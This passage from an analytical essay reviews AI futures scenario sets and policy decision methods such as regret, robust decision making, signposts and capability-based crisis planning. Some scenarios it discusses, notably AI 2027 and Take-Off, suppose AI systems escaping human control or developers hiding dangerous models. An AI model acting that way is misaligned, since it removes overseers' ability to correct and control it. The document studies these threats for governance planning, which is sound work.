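The set has gaps, however. Take-Off is the only scenario with very fast progress, and it also has the worst security, so a department whose policy failed there could not easily tell whether the speed or the loss of control caused the failure. The set also has no scenario in which AI is highly capable but few organisations use it, so a policy that works in all five scenarios could still fail in that situation. The Office acknowledges that use could stay low, for instance if laws or habits hold firms back.

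Some of the revisions were editorial choices rather than results of a consistency check. The Office merged two earlier scenarios about AI escaping control into Take-Off, and added Augmented Growth to give a more balanced picture of risks and opportunities. Balance is a reasonable aim for a document that many departments share, but it means the proportion of hopeful to grim scenarios reflects what the officials wanted readers to consider, not how likely those scenarios are.

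### Why the British set leaves out British policy

Leaving UK policy out of the scenarios lets officials try different policies against the same future. It also lets teams with opposing aims use the same scenarios, such as one that wants to restrict open-weight models and another that wants to subsidise them.

The separation is not quite complete. In Augmented Growth, the European Union and the Five Eyes countries have agreed on shared safety standards. The UK is one of the Five Eyes, so its government must have agreed to them. If a department used this scenario to test whether Britain should push for an international agreement, it would already be assuming much of the answer.

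Other governments do act in the scenarios, sometimes in ways that determine what Britain can do. In Take-Off, the American government joins the leading US companies in a partnership that controls the best systems, and gives its Five Eyes partners limited access several months after getting access itself. A British testing institute could still see models before the public did, but only on the American government's terms. The Office also warns that public trust may be one of the strongest influences on adoption, especially if distrust leads governments to intervene, though the scenarios exclude intervention by the British government.

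### When the combinations multiply

Convergence Analysis estimates that people can reason straightforwardly about at most four to six factors, depending on how many values each can take. Hua and Belfield (2023) reached that limit with five factors in *Effective Enforceability of EU Competition Law Under AI Development Scenarios*, which examines whether the European Union could still enforce its competition law as AI developed. Four of the factors had three values each: which inputs matter most for progress, how fast progress is, what AI can do, and how many actors are in the lead. The fifth had six values and covered whether those actors are companies or states, and whether they compete or cooperate. Together, the factors give 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 6 = 486 possible combinations.

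486 futures are too many to assess a law carefully in each, so Hua and Belfield took the factors one at a time, which left only 18 values to assess. A forerunner of the paper, Verfassungsblog's *Effective Enforceability of EU Competition Law Under Different AI Development Scenarios* (2022), used the same method with six factors. It concluded that competition law would remain a strong tool in some futures and could become much weaker in others.

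An analyst who takes this shortcut misses effects that appear only when factors combine. A regulator might cope with very fast progress if many companies compete, or with a single dominant company if progress is slow enough to finish a case that takes years. If one dominant company progressed fast, the regulator could fail, because the company's position might be beyond challenge before the case ended. An analyst who judged speed and the number of companies separately would record two manageable problems. Convergence Analysis gives another example. Most people worried about AI would prefer AGI to arrive later, but if making it safe turned out to be easy, an earlier arrival might be better.

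Kilian, Ventura and Bailey (2022), in *Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence*, kept the combinations and used a computer to deal with them. They listed 14 factors, including how suddenly AI improves, which region leads, how strongly countries compete and what international bodies exist. Each factor had three or four conditions. They counted 47 conditions in all and calculated 15,116,544 combinations, but their printed multiplication has four factors with four conditions and ten with three, which makes 46. A forty-seventh condition would raise the total to about 20 million. Either total is far too large for anyone to read through.

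The researchers worked with pairs of conditions rather than full combinations. Forty-six conditions in 14 factors form just under a thousand pairs across different factors, which a computer can score and a small team can check. In a survey, experts from the public and private sectors rated how likely each condition was and how much it would affect security and stability. The researchers combined these ratings for every pair, removed pairs that contradicted each other, and grouped the rest into four scenarios, which they called balancing act, accelerating change, shadow intelligent networks and emergence.

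Checking conditions in pairs can miss contradictions, because three conditions can be compatible two at a time and still be impossible together. In the survey, experts rated each condition separately, so they did not directly judge whether two conditions would make each other more likely. The researchers had to supply those relationships in later steps.

A more serious weakness is that the four scenarios describe clusters of expert opinion. Convergence Analysis concludes that they can predict the future only as well as the experts can. If most respondents wrongly considered a sudden breakthrough unlikely, every combination that contained one would receive a low score, and the breakthrough could be missing from all four scenarios. Starting with 15 million combinations would not prevent this, because the same ratings filter all of them. Such errors are likely, given how far the specialists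 in the 2022 tournament underestimated AI progress. Expert ratings of likelihood are therefore a poor way to select scenarios meant to prepare people for what experts overlook.

Kilian and colleagues found that respondents were less certain about a future with one powerful AI agent and more confident about one with many interacting agents. These ratings are informative about what experts believed in the early 2020s, but they don't measure how likely those futures are.

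### Maps of causes and branches

Planners can draw a causal map to show how one condition leads to another, which a list of combinations does not show. Each factor is a point on the map, and an arrow runs from each cause to its effect. For the testing institute, one arrow might run from competition between developers to hurried releases, and another from hurried releases to the number of models that go untested. To trace a scenario, the planner sets the first factors and follows the arrows.

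*Modeling Transformative AI Risks*, by Clarke and colleagues, is the largest example that Convergence Analysis discusses. It maps 26 factors that bear on the chance of an existential catastrophe, each with a smaller model of its own. Policy planners can use the map to mark exactly where a measure would act. A law on access to models, for example, would change one arrow, and a planner could then trace all the effects that follow. But one wrong or missing arrow can mislead the planner about all of those effects, and Convergence Analysis doubts that a simple diagram can capture risks that are both complex and unprecedented. It adds that safety engineers have been moving away from cause-and-effect diagrams for similar reasons.

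A branching diagram is easier to build. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) contains a graph that starts at the present and splits wherever events could go either way. One split concerns how much cognitive ability an AI system would need to gain a decisive advantage over everyone else. The graph is meant to identify the splits, not to predict which branch the world will follow. It helps in deciding what to watch, although the person who draws it still chooses where the branches are.

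### One detailed story

*AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, follows a single branch in great detail. In it, a fictional American company's AI systems gradually take over AI research while a Chinese rival tries to catch up. Kokotajlo and his co-authors started from the present, wrote about a short period, asked what would happen next, and continued until they reached an ending. They discarded the draft and started over several times. They also drew on comments from more than 100 people and on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which participants play decision-makers responding to an unfolding scenario. They finished the first ending, in which the race continues and AI escapes human control, before writing a second in which the leading company slows down.

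The British officials first chose factors and combined them, then wrote stories to fit the combinations. Their set therefore covers a wider range of possibilities, but each story explains less about how its outcome would come about. Kokotajlo and his co-authors had to say what causes each step in their story, and they supported it with numerical projections, including one of the leading company's computing power.

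Because the scenario gives dates and figures, people can check it against events, and it has already been tested more than most scenario sets ever are. In early 2026 the AI Futures Project, where Kokotajlo works, graded the scenario's predictions for 2025. It judged most of the qualitative predictions to be on schedule, and estimated very roughly that measurable progress had moved at 65 per cent of the scenario's pace. At that pace, an event that the scenario places two years after its start would come after about three. These grades are a self-assessment, and 2025 is the least contentious year in the scenario. The later years depend on AI speeding up its own development, so the ratio for 2025 may not hold.

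Experts still disagree about whether such a story informs planners or anchors them, meaning that they start from its dates and details and adjust too little. Much of the case for it is that people remember a story more easily than a radar chart with six axes. A minister who has read about a company hiding a dangerous model from its government can ask officials what they would do about it. Writing in detail also exposes vague thinking, because an author who has to describe what happens in a given month must explain how the government found out about the model.

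Each detail added to a scenario makes it more vivid but less likely. Suppose a scenario has ten steps, and each has an 80 per cent chance of following from the one before. The chance that all ten occur is about 11 per cent, but a reader who finds each step convincing may conclude that the whole scenario is probable. The title of "AI 2027" added to the confusion, because many readers took it as a plain forecast. The authors considered 2027 one of the most likely single years for the breakthrough, but their median estimates were later.

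A single story like *AI 2027* is well suited to finding out how a failure might unfold and who would have to notice it, but basing a plan on that story alone could lead to expensive mistakes. In *AI 2027*, a few companies hold the leading models and keep them private, so a government that built its testing institute around that story would invest in access to those companies. Much of that investment would be wasted in a future like Open Frontier, where capable models circulate freely.

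### Five stories with two endings each

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, tried to describe several futures in narrative detail. CFG's *The future of AI* presents five scenarios, each with two endings. In Plateau, for example, AI progress stalls in 2026, and the leading company bets its remaining resources on one enormous training run. In the first ending, the results are disappointing, investors leave, and cheap, modest AI spreads to everyone's benefit. In the second, the run succeeds, but a rival then releases a similar model for anyone to download, and hackers remove its safeguards. The other scenarios are Diplomacy, Arms Race, Take-off and Big AI, in which a few companies dominate.

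CFG sorts the five scenarios for readers by two variables, whether progress is fast or gradual and whether one actor dominates or several compete, but it built them from a larger set of factors. According to CFG's account, the team began with 25 factors and kept nine that were as independent as possible. It turned each into a yes-or-no question, such as whether AI agents can speed up AI research at least threefold, which gave 512 possible sets of answers. The team discarded pairs and triplets of answers that it found inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, grouped the rest into about ten stories, and revised them with 20 outside experts. In Arms Race, the team had assumed that rivalry would end in open conflict, and it added an ending with a long stand-off after some experts objected. The team chose not to attach likelihoods to the scenarios.

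Two of the team's exclusions deserve scrutiny. Unless there was an international agreement, the team ruled out scenarios in which one developer is at least a year ahead of all competitors while the United States leads China by less than a year. These conditions contradict each other if the leading developer is American. Taken literally, though, both would also hold if a Chinese developer were a year ahead of everyone, and European governments might well want to consider that future. The team also left out futures in which powerful open-weight models cause no large-scale harm. It did so because it considered misuse more relevant to policy and wanted a manageable number of scenarios, not because it thought these futures unlikely. Anyone using the set to decide whether to restrict open-weight models would need the missing case, because without it the scenarios are biased towards restriction.

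The CFG scenarios are also less independent of *AI 2027* than their different form suggests. Kokotajlo and his co-author Eli Lifland were among CFG's experts. CFG used the computing projections from *AI 2027* as an upper limit for its own, and drew on a similar narrative that Kokotajlo had written in 2021. At least two of its other advisers, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Hamish Hobbs, later advised the British government on the 2026 edition. The field is small, so this overlap is not improper. But when several scenario sets feature AI that automates its own research and a race between the United States and China, a planner should not count each set as a separate confirmation.

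### Scenarios drafted by AI

CFG took eight months to build its scenarios, and AI developments overtook parts of them while the team was still writing. Language models can shorten the work considerably. In the OECD's *Instant Scenarios*, two officials describe preparing scenarios for strategy meetings when they had minutes for a job that normally takes weeks. They spent about half their time without AI, deciding what the exercise was for and listing the people and outside forces that could affect their work.

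The officials then gave a language model seven prompts in turn, correcting each answer before moving on. The first supplied the background. In the next three, they asked for the organisation's objectives, for changes among its partners that could disrupt those objectives, and for surprising political, economic, technological, social or environmental changes. In the last three, they had the model combine these into four contrasting stories, write two strategic questions for each story, and put everything into a table.

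The officials recommend using the results only for informal discussion among colleagues who know that the scenarios are fiction. They also tell users to check for bias and disclose that AI wrote the drafts. Their view that such models merely reproduce patterns of text and have no knowledge of how the world works now seems too sweeping, given how close AI systems have come to the best human forecasters. But a model that is good at forecasting the most probable outcome may still be a poor source of futures that nobody has thought of, and the officials did not compare the AI-drafted scenarios with ones that people had written.

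The officials acknowledge that speed has another drawback. People who build scenarios together spend weeks arguing about which factors matter and which combinations make sense, and some of the value comes from that argument. A department that receives four finished scenarios in ten minutes skips it. The time saved may be better used to make more scenarios than a team could write by hand. For instance, a model could draft the combinations that the British officials and CFG left out, and people could then argue about those.

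## How to choose a policy when several futures are possible

A policy that works well in one scenario may fail in another, so a government with a good set of scenarios still has to choose between policies. Suppose a government is considering three ways to regulate the most capable AI models. Under a waiting policy, it adds no rules until it knows more. Under a staged policy, it founds a testing institute, requires developers to report on their models, and prepares stronger rules for later. Under a strict policy, it immediately requires developers to get a licence before training any large model.

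Officials score each policy in three futures: slow progress, progress at today's pace, and take-off, in which AI takes over AI research and improves extremely quickly. The scores are also invented, and they combine economic benefit with harm avoided.

| Policy | Slow progress | Continued progress | Take-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 10 | 4 | −20 |
| Staged | 7 | 7 | −4 |
| Strict now | 1 | 5 | 2 |

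Waiting is best if progress slows, because rules would then cost money and prevent little harm, but waiting is disastrous in a take-off. Strict rules never produce a disaster but sacrifice most of the benefit if progress slows. The staged policy is best only if progress continues at today's pace.

### Three rules for choosing

The usual rule for decisions under risk is to choose the policy with the highest expected value, which is its average score weighted by probability. If officials give slow progress a probability of 0.5, continued progress 0.4 and take-off 0.1, Staged has an expected value of 0.5 × 7 + 0.4 × 7 + 0.1 × (−4) = 5.9. Wait has 4.6 and Strict now has 2.7, so Staged is the best choice under this rule.

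Which policy scores highest depends on how probable each future is. With probabilities of 0.7, 0.28 and 0.02 for the three futures, Wait scores highest with 7.7 points, compared with 6.8 for Staged. With probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, Strict scores highest with 2.7, Staged gets 1.5, and Wait falls to −6.8.

Officials who distrust all these probabilities could compare worst cases instead. The lowest score is −20 for Wait, −4 for Staged and 1 for Strict now, so they would choose Strict now. Because this rule ignores everything except each policy's lowest score, they would still choose Strict now if take-off had a one-in-a-million chance, or if Wait scored 1,000 points under slow progress.

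A less extreme rule uses regret, the gap between the result of the chosen policy and the best result any available policy would have had in the scenario that happened. If progress slows, for example, a government with strict rules gets 1 point when it could have had 10, so its regret is 9.

| Regret | Slow progress | Continued progress | Take-off | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 3 | 22 | 22 |
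| Staged | 3 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Strict now | 9 | 2 | 0 | 9 |

Staged has the smallest maximum regret, so this rule favours it without any probabilities. But an official could change the result by adding an option that nobody would choose. Suppose someone proposes a ban on training new models and scores it at −15, −5 and 12. The ban loses because its largest regret is 25. Its high score in a take-off, however, raises Staged's largest regret to 16 and Strict now's to only 10, so the rule switches to Strict now.

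Lempert and colleagues note other flaws in the rule that the statistician L. J. Savage described. When a group uses the rule, an opinion carries the same weight however many people hold it, participants can manipulate the result by lying about how seriously they take a future, and a very unlikely disaster can dominate the choice.

### What a forecast is worth

The government could pay for better forecasts before it chooses. With a perfect forecast, it would wait if progress was going to slow, adopt the staged policy if progress was going to continue, and impose strict rules before a take-off. Under the first set of probabilities, choosing this way would score 0.5 × 10 + 0.4 × 7 + 0.1 × 2 = 8.0 points on average, compared with 5.9 for the best policy without the forecast. The difference of 2.1 points is the value of perfect information, which is the most that any real forecast about these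 three futures can be worth.

A forecast has no value for a choice it cannot change. Suppose a study has a two-in-three chance of lowering the probability of take-off from 10 to 5 per cent, and a one-in-three chance of raising it to 20. If the other two futures keep their relative odds, Staged has the highest expected value either way, so the government would do the same thing without the study, however good it is. Changing the forecast date for AGI from 2047 to 2060 would not help either if officials already counted both dates as slow progress.

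It can be hard to guess how much different partial forecasts are worth. Knowing for certain whether progress will slow is worth 1.5 points, because half the time the government would switch to waiting and gain 3. Knowing for certain whether take-off is coming is worth only 0.9. A tenth of the time, the government would learn that take-off was coming, adopt strict rules and gain 6 points. The rest of the time, it would learn that waiting was safe and gain only a third of a point over the staged policy.

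These calculations depend on probabilities, so people who disagree about the probabilities will also disagree about how much to spend on forecasting. Perfect information is worth 1.3 points to the adviser who puts the probability of take-off at 2 per cent and 2.4 points to the one who puts it at 50 per cent.

### Whether scenarios should carry probabilities

People who want to assign probabilities to scenarios can point out that a government acts as if it had assigned them even when it refuses to state them. If the odds of slow versus continued progress stay at five to four, strict rules have the highest expected value only when take-off is more than about 41 per cent likely. A minister who chooses strict rules because of the worst case should therefore be able to say whether she thinks take-off is roughly that likely, or whether she thinks the scores understate the disaster.

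Leaving probabilities out also gives more influence to whoever chose the scenarios. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) deliberately give every scenario equal weight in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, but they concede that the mix of scenarios then acts as the weighting. Adding three more disaster scenarios would make disaster count for more, without any argument that it was likely.

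The case against probabilities is also strong. The three advisers in the example agree on every score and still recommend three different policies. The analysis may never begin if they must first agree on probabilities. Lempert and colleagues warn of this gridlock, and also argue that subjective probabilities represent people's knowledge poorly when many uncertainties depend on one another.

It is often unclear what a scenario's probability would refer to. A probability makes sense only for the whole class of futures that a detailed narrative represents, and planners seldom say which futures that class includes. The Government Office for Science states that its five scenarios are not mutually exclusive and that the real future will include elements of each. Their probabilities would therefore not have to add up to 100 per cent, and the calculation above would not work.

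Officials can resolve much of the dispute by finding the probability at which the choice would change, as with the 20 per cent threshold for the testing institute. Here, Staged has the highest expected value whenever take-off is between about 2 and 41 per cent likely, so advisers who say 5 and 35 per cent can agree on it. An adviser who says 60 per cent would still disagree, but everyone would know that the disagreement is about whether the probability is above about 41 per cent. The thresholds depend on the scores, which are also open to dispute. If Staged scored −15 in a take-off, the range would shrink to between about 6 and 20 per cent. Probabilities seem most useful as ranges attached to clearly separated futures, after officials have worked out what each policy would do.

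### Robust decision making

Three scenarios are few enough to check by hand, but they leave out most of what could happen. Robust decision making, the method in the 2003 RAND study, uses a computer to test policies against hundreds to millions of scenarios. A robust policy gives acceptable results across many of them, though it may not be the best policy in any of them.

Analysts begin by listing the actions available, the uncertainties that decision-makers cannot control, the measures by which different people would judge success, and the relationships that connect all of these. From this they build a program that works out what each policy would lead to in each future. The program then calculates regret with the formula

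regret of policy *j* in future *f* = best result of any policy in *f* − result of *j* in *f*

and repeats the calculation for each measure of success, because a developer and a safety campaigner may rank the same outcome differently. The analysts pick a policy with small regret in most futures and have the computer search for futures in which it does badly. They revise the policy and search again. At the end, they describe the futures in which it still fails, so that decision-makers know what they are betting on. An unlikely disaster does not decide the matter automatically, as it can under the rule of smallest maximum regret.

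Lempert and colleagues demonstrated this method on sustainable development in the twenty-first century, with RAND experts standing in for the interested parties. They found no fixed policy that was robust, so they developed one that sets environmental targets for the next ten years and adjusts the measures every year to meet them, unless the cost rises too far. This policy did well across many futures under four ways of valuing the results. The experts then invented surprises, such as sharp breaks with current trends, and the team tested the policy against them. The study makes no recommendations about sustainable development. It shows how the method works, but not that governments decide better with it.

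Analysts who use the method still make choices that affect the answer. Lempert and colleagues sometimes divide regret by the best available result, because missing out on $100 matters more when the best policy earns $200 than when it earns $1 million. In the regulation example, this would change the winner from Staged to Strict now. The best score in a take-off is only 2, so Staged's regret of 6 becomes a relative regret of 3, while the largest relative regret for Strict now is 0.9. The result also depends on where officials place zero on the scale, which is arbitrary in an invented scoring system.

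For AI, the relationships are probably the biggest obstacle. Analysts can easily try a million different speeds of progress, but nobody has a tested model of how a licensing law would affect a take-off. More runs will not help if the program has that relationship wrong. Lempert and colleagues acknowledge that varying a model's structure is harder to automate than varying its numbers, and that there were no accepted standards for judging such programs. They advise including doubtful futures, because leaving out an important one does more damage than including an impossible one.

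Robustness also suits some decision-makers better than others. A government usually wants to avoid large losses, but a struggling AI company might reasonably prefer a plan that succeeds in only a few futures if it would go bankrupt in the rest anyway.

### Finding the assumptions behind a plan

Planners can do much of this work without a simulation if they already have a plan. Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993), in *Assumption-Based Planning*, describe a method that RAND developed for the US Army, and Lempert (2019), in *Robust Decision Making (RDM)*, lists it among the techniques that robust decision making combines. It has five steps:

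1. List the assumptions whose failure would force a significant change in the plan. Many will be unwritten.
2. For each one, find plausible events that would break it within the planning period.
3. Define signposts, measurable signs that an assumption is becoming more or less secure.
4. Define shaping actions, which help an assumption to hold or, if the planners would prefer it, to fail.
5. Define hedging actions, which prepare the organisation in case the assumption fails anyway.

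The staged policy, for instance, assumes that testers will see a model before it can do harm. That assumption would fail if developers began using their best models internally for months before release. The government could track the time between a developer finishing a model and the institute receiving it. It could also require access to internal models (a shaping action) and train a team to handle an incident involving a model that nobody outside the company had tested (a hedge). Dewar, in a later book also called *Assumption-Based Planning*, calls the assumptions that a plan rests on "load-bearing".

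People tend to look for threats by extending current trends. To prevent this, the RAND team asked 16 Army and RAND experts to imagine they had been asleep for 30 years and had to work out what the Army was now for. Each could ask ten yes-or-no questions about the new world, which showed which changes the experts thought would matter. One question was whether the United Nations had gained enough military force to enforce sanctions, which would undermine the assumption that the US Army played a primary role in keeping global order. All 14 people who finished the exercise worked at RAND, and almost half were serving officers, so it probably missed concerns outsiders would have raised.

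A plan can have dozens of vulnerable assumptions, and no organisation can act on all of them at once. Dewar and colleagues suggest first asking whether there will be a warning before an assumption fails. Planners can wait if the warning would leave enough time to carry out the action, or if, without a warning, they could complete it quickly after the failure. Otherwise they should consider acting now. For example, they would usually need to consider training specialist staff now, while a press statement could wait.

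Dewar and colleagues illustrate the method with Peter Schwartz's account of planning at Shell. The company was considering a multibillion-dollar platform for a North Atlantic gas field, on the assumption that gas prices would stay high. Prices depended partly on an informal agreement among European countries to buy no more than 35 per cent of their gas and oil from the Soviet Union. Shell's planners wrote a scenario in which the Soviet Union opened up and the limit lapsed, and they watched for the rise of reformers, including Mikhail Gorbachev. Shell hedged by cutting the cost of the platform and not buying other oil companies at high prices. When oil prices fell, it bought reserves for half what they had cost six months earlier.

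This is a single success story, and Shell might have been cautious even without the scenario. Dewar and colleagues accept that nobody can prove a planning method works from one plan unless a competing plan runs alongside it. They propose judging the method by whether planners find it useful, which is a much easier test to pass.

### Pathways, signposts and triggers

Officials can use signposts to detect changing conditions, but they also need to know when to act and what to do next. *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues, 2013) presents a method for deciding this, which grew out of water management in river deltas. Planners using it form a strategic vision, commit to short-term actions, and set up a framework to guide later ones.

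Planners first work out the conditions under which each action would stop meeting its goal. A dyke might be high enough for half a metre of sea-level rise, which could come in 2070 in one scenario and 2110 in another. People can agree on that limit even if they disagree about when the sea will reach it. The planners then identify which actions could take over at that point and map the possible sequences, marking where they could switch from one action to another. The map shows which early choices keep later options open. Finally, they choose the first actions, and for each later switch they choose a signpost and a trigger, the value of the signpost at which an agreed action begins.

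The trigger has to come early enough for the next action to be ready in time. Suppose the reporting rules in the staged policy become inadequate once models can complete 160-hour software tasks with a 50% success rate, and the government needs 18 months to set up licensing. If this task length doubles every seven months, it grows about sixfold in 18 months, so work on licensing has to start when models reach about 27 hours. If it doubles every four months, it grows about 23-fold, and the trigger drops to about 7 hours. Leading models had passed that level by February 2026, so at the faster pace the government would have missed its trigger. It could recover some of the lost time by drafting the licensing law in advance.

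False alarms limit how low the trigger should be. If switching to strict rules on a warning raised the staged policy's score in a take-off from −4 to 0, it would add 0.4 points on average, given a 10 per cent chance of take-off. A false alarm during continued progress would lower the score by 2 points, from 7 under staged rules to 5 under strict rules. If false alarms came in half of the continued-progress futures, they would cancel the gain.

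According to Dewar and colleagues, a good signpost is also unambiguous and hard to fake. A developer's reported test score for its own model may be neither. Mengesha and colleagues add that disagreement about where a threshold lies, or whether a system has crossed it, can block joint action. The same disagreement can weaken AI companies' if-then commitments, which are promises to take a stated precaution when a system reaches a stated capability. Any trigger also needs a body with the authority to act on it.

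### Planning what a government must be able to do

A trigger is useless if the government cannot carry out the action it is meant to start. In August 2026, Mengesha and colleagues, working in an Arcadia Impact research programme, proposed adapting capability-based planning to AI crises. Defence planners developed this approach to decide what forces must be able to do across many possible conflicts. The most likely crisis can be a poor guide because it may not arrive in the expected form. Pandemic influenza topped the British risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the preparations did not allow for people without symptoms spreading COVID-19.

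The researchers start with a library of scenarios in four groups: loss of control over AI, concentration of power, AI-assisted biological threats, and AI-assisted cyberattacks. In each group they chose three yes-or-no factors and looked for a scenario to fit every combination. For biological threats, the factors are whether somebody intends the harm, whether the actor is authorised to use the AI system for that purpose, and whether access to it is concentrated. Three factors give eight combinations per group and 32 in all, but the library has 28 scenarios by one of the paper's counts and 29 by another. The researchers wanted variety because 12 of the 15 scenarios in an older American planning set involved terrorism, which distorted the list of capabilities that officials drew from the set.

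Each government capability combines a function with a target, such as containing a deployed AI system or cutting off computing power. For every scenario, raters first ask whether the crisis creates a need for the capability, whether a competent government could improvise it in time, and whether the response would fail without it. They then rate its effectiveness and side effects on three-point scales. Raters write down their reasons before giving a score.

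A government can then apply whichever rule matches its priorities and count the scenarios in which each capability qualifies.

| Rule | A capability qualifies in a scenario if |
|---|---|
| No-regret | The crisis creates a need for it, it is at least partly effective, and its side effects are not severe |
| Decisive-only | It changes the course of the crisis and its side effects are not severe |
| Do-no-harm | It is at least partly effective and costs only money and effort |
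| Load-bearing | It is at least partly effective and has no substitute |
| Worst-case | It meets the load-bearing rule in a scenario that threatens human existence |

The researchers use "no-regret" loosely, since they don't compare a capability with the best alternative in each scenario, as a calculation of regret would require. A capability could qualify even if another did the same job better.

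In the pilot, mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries, both forms of coordination, ranked near the top under most of the rules. The decisive-only rule, which requires greater effectiveness, produced a very different order. Mobilising institutions qualified in only 4 per cent of scenarios, while containing deployed systems led with 32 per cent. The researchers suggest that if the ranking under most rules holds up, a government could start preparing before it has settled its attitude to risk. But the agreement among those rules is weaker evidence than it appears, because four of the five rules require the same minimum effectiveness and use the same ratings.

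Loss of control looked hardest to prepare for. Some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of the 13 capabilities that the team rated, with no substitute for any of them. If a government had a 90 per cent chance of having each of the 12 ready, and the chances were independent, it would have all of them only about 28 per cent of the time. The raters also estimated the share of a crisis's demands that a government could not meet by improvising. This share was 62 per cent for loss of control and 57 per cent for concentration of power, but only 38 per cent for biological threats and 36 per cent for cyberattacks, where existing institutions can handle more of the response.

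These numbers are illustrative, as the researchers say. They rated only 13 of 65 capabilities, did the rating themselves, and had at most two people rate each one. The full table would have 1,820 combinations of capability and scenario, each needing several judgements from several experts. The library also leans towards disaster, because the team favoured the more severe scenario when two fitted the same combination. It also preferred crises with a clear beginning, so gradual harms are likely to be missing.

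Mengesha and colleagues compared the crises in their library with the five British scenarios for 2030 and found that each crisis could occur in at least two of them, though only 14 per cent fitted the Slow Burn scenario. They conclude that the British government cannot dismiss the resulting needs as outside its own view of the future. That is reasonable, but their stronger claim, that the needs are therefore "no-regret", doesn't follow, because a capability that is useful in two of the futures could be a waste of money in the other three.

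The method also produces only a rough order of priorities and doesn't show how much to spend on each, or when. Two of the researchers' recommendations are still worth following because they need few resources and would be useful even if most of the ratings turned out to be wrong. One is for governments to name a lead institution for each type of crisis in advance, and the other is to check which contacts they already have with AI companies and allied regulators.

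### Testing a policy by writing out what happens

Every score in these methods summarizes an account of what a policy would do. The Staged policy, for example, gets −4 in a take-off only if the institute notices something dangerous and somebody acts on the finding. *Scenario planning for AI x-risk* argues that AI governance lacks the strategic clarity to choose between intermediate-term options. Threat models and theories of victory can provide some of that clarity.

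A threat model describes who or what would cause a harm, through which steps, and because of which weakness. Officials can judge a policy by asking which of those steps it would interrupt. If criminals might misuse an AI model that anyone can download, testing before release helps only if the government can stop the release. If a model might escape while its developer is still using it internally, testing before release comes too late. Mengesha and colleagues criticise existing policies for relying on a small number of threat models, so officials should test a policy against several, including some that its drafters consider unlikely.

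A theory of victory explains how the world could reach a lasting good outcome and what would have to go right. In one theory, the United States and China agree to limit the training of dangerous models and can check each other's compliance. In another, defenders use AI to fix weaknesses faster than attackers can find them. A strict licensing law might support the first by giving a government a working system to offer in negotiations, but it could hinder the second if it delayed defenders' tools. A policy that blocks a threat without fitting any theory of victory may still be worth having, but its supporters should admit that its protection is temporary.

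AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* proposes a more detailed test. A policy's proponent tries to write a plausible scenario in which the policy makes the world better, asking at each step what happens next and whether everyone involved is following their incentives. Unlike scenario planning, scenario scrutiny focuses on testing and improving one proposal. If nobody can write a plausible scenario in which the policy solves the hard problems, it is probably flawed. Being able to write one is much weaker evidence that the policy is good, and is not enough to justify adopting it.

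The post gives several examples of problems that such writing can expose. A call for "democratic, multinational development" of AGI may contain no proposal once its author has to say who does what. A plan to retrain displaced workers may rest on a comparison with earlier machines, which could not also do the workers' new jobs. A plan to beat China to AGI may not cover the year after the victory.

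The AI Futures Project also found that its draft had the United States and China agree to pause development before much of the technology for checking compliance existed. The writers added a crash programme earlier in the story to develop that technology, which changed what they recommended governments do now.

The post's treatment of legal liability is less convincing. It considers a liability law in the world of *AI 2027*, where a company must either keep using a possibly dangerous internal model or lose its lead to a Chinese rival, and finds that the law would make little difference. That is fair for that future, but the law might matter a great deal if the main danger were misuse of products already on sale. The post accepts this objection and adds that a modest policy can be worthwhile without solving the whole problem. It suggests asking how far the author had to depart from the expected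 future to make the policy matter.

Incentives are also an uncertain guide to behaviour. One reader objected that leaders sometimes act from pride or on a whim, and that a public insult could change American AI policy without any change in national interests. The post allows for irrational behaviour if the writer explains it, but a writer can explain almost anything afterwards. A writer who controls both the policy and the story can also make the policy succeed. Letting an opponent decide what the other countries and companies do would be a harder test of the policy. The AI Futures Project recognises that a detailed story can make its writer overconfident, and recommends looking for policies that would also work in many other futures.

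Scrutiny can change the scores as well as the policy. Suppose officials write out how the staged policy would unfold in a take-off. The institute finds a dangerous ability in March and the government proposes emergency powers in April, but parliament doesn't pass them until the following year. By then, AI systems have gone through several more generations. The policy has achieved little more than waiting would have, so the officials lower its score from −4 to −15. With the first set of probabilities, Staged still has the highest expected value, but its lead over Wait shrinks from 1.3 points to 0.2. Its largest regret rises to 17, so the regret rule favours Strict now instead. The officials could switch to strict rules, or they could keep the staged policy and ask parliament to pass the emergency powers before anyone needs them.

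## How governments and international bodies bring scenarios and forecasts into planning

An official who finds a flaw in a policy by writing a scenario still has to report it to someone who can change the policy. One can check whether a government has arranged for this by asking whether the deciding body must consider work on possible futures, whether anyone supplies that work, and whether any decision is known to have changed as a result. The table applies these questions to futures work on AI.

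| Futures work | Does anyone have to consider it? | Who supplies it? | Known change to a named decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| British AI scenarios for 2030 | No | The Government Office for Science | None |
| British risk registers, where they cover AI | Ministers keep the listed risks under review | Government departments | None |
| The Pentagon's committee on AI futures | Yes, until the end of 2027 | The committee itself | None yet, as its report is due in January 2027 |
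| The White House's Super Intelligence Force | It must report to the president in 120 days | The task force itself | None yet |
| RAND Forecasting Initiative | No | Forecasters in contests that RAND runs | None |
| The OECD's AI scenarios | No | The OECD | None |

The last column is weaker evidence than it looks. Officials usually advise ministers in private, and the public does not see the improvements they make to a policy before announcing it. But the bodies that produce scenarios have a strong incentive to publicise their successes.

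### The British scenarios in the departments

In its June 2026 edition, the Government Office for Science claims that its earlier AI scenarios "have been used widely across government", including for stress tests, which check how a policy would perform in each scenario. It makes this claim in the foreword, summary and introduction, each time without naming a department, a policy or a weakness that a test exposed. No department appears to have published such a test either. The claim may well be true, but the Office is describing demand for its own product, and "used" could include workshops that didn't change anyone's mind.

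Departments do not have to use the scenarios. The Office offers briefings, workshops and guidance, and says it hopes the set will become a "shared baseline" for long-term planning. According to Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (2026), the Office recommends that teams ask how they would meet their objectives in each scenario, what they would measure to tell which one was approaching, and where their plans would fail. It also recommends that they consider which future they would prefer, how people elsewhere in the world would see the same futures, and whether their own proposals make some of them more likely.

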